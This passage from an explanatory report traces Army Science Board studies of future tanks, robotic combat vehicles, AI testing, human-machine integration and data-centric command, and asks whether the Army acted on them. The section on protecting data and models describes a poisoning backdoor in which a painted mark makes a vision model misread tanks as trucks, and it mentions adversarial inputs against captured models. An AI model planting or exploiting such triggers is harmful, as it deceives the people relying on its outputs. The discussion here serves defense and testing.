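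The panel wanted engineers to design the vehicle around its computers, with artificial intelligence helping the crew find targets, plan routes and predict breakdowns. It also warned that a smaller crew handling more information could become overloaded, and proposed measuring this in simulators. Its spending plan still favored traditional tank components, with $85 million for computing and AI and $925 million for guns, ammunition and loading systems. Some of that gap reflects the cost of hardware and the panel's hope of borrowing from commercial AI.

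The panel took the M1's development as its model. The Army had proved the main components before combining them in a tank, and the panel wanted to use nine testbeds to do the same for the new vehicle. The testbeds would cost $2.27 billion, and competing prototypes would add $700 million. The panel admitted that the M1 programme offered no precedent for robotics or AI.

The board did not present the fiscal 2020 study until July 2023, after the cancelled vote and the 2021 suspension. The study concluded that the M1 "will not dominate" the battlefield of 2040 and proposed an investment of $3 billion to $4 billion. The first phase had already proposed about $3 billion. The Army can measure the tank's excess weight now but must wait many years to check the 2040 forecast.

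### From the robotics strategy to the M1E3

In March 2017, two months after the board published the robot study, the Army issued its first strategy for robotic and autonomous systems. The strategy was already in draft in 2016, so the timing alone does not show that the study influenced it. The training command produced the strategy and had also sponsored the study, so either could easily have influenced the other.

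The Robotic Combat Vehicle programme is a closer match. The Army planned light, medium and heavy versions. The heavy one, at 20 to 30 tons with a gun able to destroy tanks, closely resembled the board's design. In 2020 soldiers in Colorado experimented with converted troop carriers they controlled from modified Bradleys, much like the first phase of the campaign of learning. But the Ground Vehicle Systems Center was involved in both efforts. Robert Sadowski, who had advised the 2016 panel, was briefing board members on the centre's robotics research by January 2019. The Army's vehicle engineers could have taken the same path without the board's advice.

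The Army never built the heavy version. The 2016 panel had warned that a firm cost target was essential, and Army leaders later objected to the cost of even the light vehicle. In 2025 the Army halted the programme and turned towards cheaper machines and human-machine integration, its term for building robots and software into units alongside soldiers.

The Army has also adopted modular, open designs of the kind the panel recommended. This is weak evidence that it followed the panel's advice, because Congress passed a law requiring such designs for major weapon programmes in December 2016, before the board's report came out.

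On 6 September 2023, about seven weeks after the board presented its second tank study, the Army announced the M1E3, a lighter version of the Abrams. It cancelled the next planned upgrade of the M1A2 because the tank could not gain more capability without gaining weight. The board had said much the same, but the Army did not credit it in the announcement, and seven weeks is very little time to prepare such a decision. The board's 2019 study is a more plausible influence, since Army leaders had received its findings four years earlier, but much of its evidence about weight came from the Army's own engineers and transport specialists.

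The Army's solution also differs from the board's. The 2019 panel wanted a vehicle designed from scratch and argued that any serious attempt to cut the M1's weight would amount to a new design anyway. The M1E3 is a redesign of the existing tank and keeps a crew. The CSIS commentary calls on the Army to consider giving up a large part of its crewed tank force, though it acknowledges that robots still need remote pilots and that jamming can interfere with them.

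## Studies of AI, data and human-machine integration since 2019

When Mark Esper requested the tank study in January 2019, the board was also starting a study of artificial intelligence at his direction. The board's earlier work had mostly treated AI as one part of a robot or a tank. In later studies, the board examined the software itself, the data it learns from, and how soldiers and commanders would use it.

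Much less is public about these studies than about the vehicle studies. The titles and meeting notices for the five studies listed below are public, as are the detailed questions for three of them. Web searches found no report, briefing or minutes for any of the five, although copies may exist in the Defense Technical Information Center, the military's archive of research reports, or in the government's database of advisory committees.

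| Study | Requested by | Scheduled vote | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield Uses of Artificial Intelligence | Secretary of the Army | 17 July 2019 | Open |
| Testing, Validating, and Protecting Army use of AI and Machine Learning Models | Unknown | 26 September 2023 | Closed (trade secrets) |
| Future Human Machine Integration in the Army | Unknown | 12 July 2024 | Open |
| Transformation of Intelligence Processing, Exploitation, Dissemination | Unknown | 12 July 2024 | Closed (classified) |
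| Data-Centric Command and Control | General James Rainey | 30 January 2025 | Closed (trade secrets) |

A notice shows that members were due to vote, not that they approved anything.

### Battlefield uses of AI

According to Inside Defense's *Army Science Board conducting study of AI on the battlefield* (2019), Esper asked the panel to identify battlefield functions that AI could improve, find the technical, policy and cultural problems specific to the Army, and recommend how the Army could use work by industry, laboratories and universities. A Department of the Army notice put the study on the agenda for an open session that July, alongside studies of talent management, Army Futures Command and the Corps of Engineers. The board adopted its tank study the same month, so the meeting presumably went ahead.

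The Army already had an AI task force working on the same questions. It had set up the task force under Army Futures Command, its modernisation headquarters, on 2 October 2018, three months before news of the board's study. The Army AI Task Force (2020) listed its duties as finding existing machine-learning projects, building a testbed, reviewing policies that slowed the use of AI, and planning how to develop skilled staff. In May 2019, two months before the board's scheduled vote, the task force published the Army's AI strategy.

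Army Futures Command then finished its own study, *Future Study Plan 2019*, on 27 August 2019. It called for standard data formats, precise definitions of the problems that AI should solve, and software that can explain its recommendations. It also called for enough computing power near the front to keep AI working when the enemy jams communications. Whether or not the board's findings were similar, a later Army programme that matched these proposals would not be evidence of the board's influence, because the command had been working on its study since December 2017.

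By October 2019 the task force was developing software to recognise military vehicles in images, predict helicopter maintenance and help match officers to jobs. All eight of the command's modernisation teams had visited it to look for gaps that AI might fill, which was close to the first part of Esper's request. Sheftick (2019), in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, attributes much of the task force's speed to existing robotics work at Carnegie Mellon University, its main partner, and does not mention the board. The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which opened a five-year call for research proposals in May 2024, appears to be the task force's successor. The board may have influenced some of the task force's later choices, but it can't be credited with creating the task force or the strategy.

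### Why learned software is harder to test

The 2023 study was about how the Army could tell whether an AI system works. Engineers can read the rules in rule-based software. If a robot must return to base after losing its control link for 30 seconds, testers can check what happens at 29 seconds and at 31. Complex rule-based programs still have bugs, but engineers can usually trace a failure to particular instructions and fix them.

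A learned model has no explicit instruction for recognising a tank. During training, software adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model gives the right answers on example images. Those answers may depend on features that nobody intended, such as the muddy ground under most of the example tanks. Reading the code doesn't reveal this, so testers must rely heavily on trying the model on new examples.

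The chance that a model with an error rate of *p* makes no mistakes on *n* independent examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 images without an error, testers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the test images resemble those the model will process in use, which an enemy will try to prevent by changing the look of its vehicles or using decoys. Retraining the model also changes its behaviour, so the old results may no longer apply.

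The board put several of these problems to companies, laboratories and universities in the Department of the Army's *Army Science Board Request for Information*, with answers due by 12 May 2023. It asked how to measure an AI system's reliability against an opposing force that was trying to win and had its own AI. It also asked how a unit could depend on systems that different companies had trained in different ways, perhaps years apart, and how, "if at all", the usual verification and validation procedures applied to training data.

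### Protecting the data and the model

Inside Defense reported that an earlier Army secretary, Ryan McCarthy, had already asked the board to study whether soldiers could trust that nobody had tampered with the information on their devices. The study was called "Data Integrity for Operating Force Decision Making". McCarthy left office in January 2021, shortly before the Pentagon suspended its advisory committees, and the study's outcome is unclear.

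Tampering can damage a machine-learning model long before a soldier sees any information from it. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to the training data. For example, an attacker could add images of tanks that carry a certain painted mark and label them as trucks. The model might then recognise ordinary tanks and pass its tests, but mistake any tank with the mark for a truck.

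The board's 2023 request covered encryption, privacy, security audits, protection against poisoning, and recovery after an attack. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, and a digital signature can show that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Neither helps if the data was already bad when the Army collected or bought it. Recovery is difficult because deleting the poisoned images does not remove what the model has learned from them. The Army would generally need to restore an earlier, clean version or retrain the model, and both require reliable records of which data went into which version.

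The finished model also needs protection. An enemy who captures a robot may be able to copy the model inside it and look for inputs that fool it. The board's original title referred to "data sets" and the final one to "models", so the panel may have widened its scope to include such attacks.

### A closed vote on testing

The board had told respondents to expect open deliberation on the AI study around 23 July 2023. However, the Department of the Army's *U.S. Army Science Board Open Meeting; Notice* (2023) omitted the study from the agenda for that month's voting session. The department's *U.S. Army Science Board Closed Meeting Notice* (2023) later allotted 75 minutes on 26 September for the study's briefing, deliberation and vote.

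The government published that notice on 25 September, one day before the meeting, so nobody who learned of the meeting from it could have met the ten-day deadline for written statements.

The Army closed the session under the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. This is a little surprising, because the board had refused to review any response marked "Proprietary". The sensitive material presumably came from elsewhere, perhaps from contractors' briefings.

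Much of the discussion of AI testing was already public. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, March 2022) lists outside recommendations on verification, reliability and safety for the Army's weapons engineers. Its sources include a 2019 report by the Defense Innovation Board and the 2021 report of a national commission on AI. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises a workshop held by the Academies' board on Army research in September 2022. The Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* reports that another 2022 workshop, for the Air Force, covered the corruption of AI by cyberattack.

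The Army has since described an environment for training and verifying models and checking them for "drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. Planned uses include target recognition for a new infantry vehicle, according to an article from NTSA, a military training and simulation association. The environment fits the problems in the board's request, but it also fits advice the Army was getting from others. Without access to the board's recommendations, outsiders cannot tell whether they affected the Army's rules for testing AI.

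### Human-machine integration

The board had studied soldiers and robots working together not long before. A classified study called "Manned Unmanned Teaming" was due for a closed vote in July 2018, according to Inside Defense. The 2024 study of human-machine integration was unclassified, and the Army announced it a full month ahead in the Department of the Army's *U.S. Army Science Board Open Meeting Notice* (2024). The public could attend and, with the board's permission, comment from the floor. The panel shared its session with a study of what to do with mud and sand dredged from waterways. (The Army later changed the session times and added another environmental study, according to the Department of the Army's *U.S. Army Science Board Open Meeting Notice; Correction* (2024).)

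By then the Army had been working on human-machine integration for at least several months. *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) dates the initiative to 2023 and traces it to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth's goal of "no blood for first contact", which meant sending robots ahead of soldiers to meet the enemy. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* shows infantry soldiers trying out a robotic dog in an experiment on 17 March 2024. The Army staff also had a Human Machine Integration Division, whose chief presented the slides *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)* (Hatfield, 2024), dated 9 July, three days before the board's scheduled vote.

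General Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, was one of the idea's main advocates, according to Inside Defense's report on the coming vote. The board therefore can't take credit for the initiative, the early experiments or the new division.

The board's advice might have changed the design of the Army's network linking soldiers to robots or the number of robots in its first human-machine platoon, but there is no public recommendation to compare with either. The Army wanted a final draft of the network's requirements by 30 September 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *Advancing Military Robotics*. Army Futures Command held its fourth summit on the subject that November and aimed to have equipment ready for testing within 18 to 24 months. The Army later planned to field the platoon in fiscal 2027, according to Shephard's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*.

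A group called Team Future Storm produced a separate study, apparently for Rainey, of how human-machine integration might change warfare between 2030 and 2040. He therefore seems to have had more than one source of advice on the subject, which would make even a close match hard to interpret.

### Intelligence processing

The classified study on the same day's agenda covered what the military calls processing, exploitation and dissemination. This means turning raw material such as drone video and intercepted signals into something an analyst can interpret, and getting the result to the people who need it. The study's full title includes "an Analysis Engine", which suggests software but does not establish that the panel recommended AI.

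According to ExecutiveGov's *DCS G-8 Karl Gingrich on How the Army Wants to Use AI*, Lieutenant General Karl Gingrich announced in 2025 that soldiers would soon use AI in the Army Intelligence Data Platform, a cloud system for organising intelligence. This overlaps with the study's general subject, but too broadly to count as evidence that the Army acted on the study.

### Data-centric command

Command and control is the work of deciding what a force should do and directing it. A network-centric approach focuses on connecting units and their computers so that they can exchange messages, but each program may still keep its data in its own format. If ten programs all need to exchange data, linking every pair takes 45 connections, and adding an eleventh program takes ten more.

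In a data-centric approach, programs share data in common formats, labeled to show what it is, where it came from and who may use it. Ten programs then need only ten connections to the shared system. An artillery unit could combine a drone's report of a target with the positions of friendly troops and the ammunition available, without a soldier copying figures from one screen to another. Sharing also makes bad data more dangerous, because one wrong position can reach every program that uses it.

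Rainey requested the board's study, according to a spokesperson cited in *Army board will study how to streamline command and control through data* (Sukharev, 2024). The panel first asked companies what had gone wrong when they adopted data-centric methods and what they would advise the Pentagon to do. The Department of the Army's *Army Science Board Request for Information* on the subject, issued on 17 May 2024, gave them two weeks to reply. In September the panel asked universities and research centres which measures of performance had improved and by how much. This second request, also from the Department of the Army, allowed answers of up to five pages.

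(Both requests also refer to "AI data set protection and testing". That phrase appears to be left over from the 2023 request, so it is poor evidence that this panel studied AI.)

In June 2024 the panel was already collecting information for the study, although senior leaders were still reviewing its terms of reference. The spokesperson did not expect the study to be complete until July 2025, but the board scheduled its vote for January 2025. According to the Department of the Army's *U.S. Army Science Board Partially Closed Meeting Notice* (2025), members were to spend an hour on it in closed session.

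That notice gives the study's purpose as assessing the Army's "implementation" of a data-centric framework, so the Army had evidently adopted the idea already. The U.S. Army's *Army Data Plan* (2022) had set the goal of a "data-centric Army" two years before the study and identified warfighting as the most complex area. According to War on the Rocks, the Army's new programme, Next Generation Command and Control, has a software layer that brings data together and modular computers that commanders can spread among vehicles and buildings. The board did not originate data-centric command, but it may have helped to refine this programme, and it was at least advising a general who could act on its advice.

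### Other advisers since 2025

There is no sign of another board study on AI after the January 2025 vote. The other study on that day's agenda was about medical forces. The Army has meanwhile sought advice on AI directly from technology companies. In September 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll gathered about 15 chief executives for an exercise that launched Project ARIA, an effort to bring AI into the Army quickly, according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* that in June 2026 the Army commissioned three more technology executives into Detachment 201, a unit meant to connect the Army with the commercial sector.

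The link between advice and action is much clearer for Project ARIA than for any of the board's AI studies, because the Army itself credits the exercise. Company executives can also offer recent experience of building AI, but they may have products to sell, a conflict of interest that the board's rules are meant to prevent.

### The case for closed doors, and the cost

There are good reasons to close some of these sessions. A frank report on AI testing would probably list weaknesses that the Army had not fixed, and an enemy could use it to decide which data to poison or which sensors to fool. Companies may also refuse to discuss failures if competitors can read about them, so a panel that depends on briefings would learn less.

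The Army closed the 2023 session under an exemption that protects commercial information, not for the first of these reasons. That exemption could justify withholding a contractor's test results, but hardly the board's general advice on how the Army should test models.

Secrecy makes the advice hard for outsiders to check. They can't see whether the panel tested companies' claims or simply repeated them, whether its recommendations favoured the companies that briefed it, or whether the Army ignored a warning. A partial check is possible for the 2023 and 2024 requests, because the board promised to let the public see a list of respondents and whether it had used their submissions.

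Other boards publish more than the Army Science Board without releasing everything. According to its *DSB Reports*, the Defense Science Board released unclassified reports and executive summaries and restricted the rest to people with the right access. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board released an abstract of a study on responsible AI in combat, including the study's four recommendations, according to Inside Defense. The Army Science Board could do the same for its study of AI testing.

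Presenting a study in open session does not guarantee a public report. The board released its study of the 2040 battlefield on 31 August 2023, six weeks after presenting it in open session, according to Inside Defense's *ASB report on 2040 battlefield and implications for 5GCV* (2023). The 2019 AI study and the 2024 study of human-machine integration were also on the agendas of open sessions, but their findings are as hard to find as those of the closed studies.
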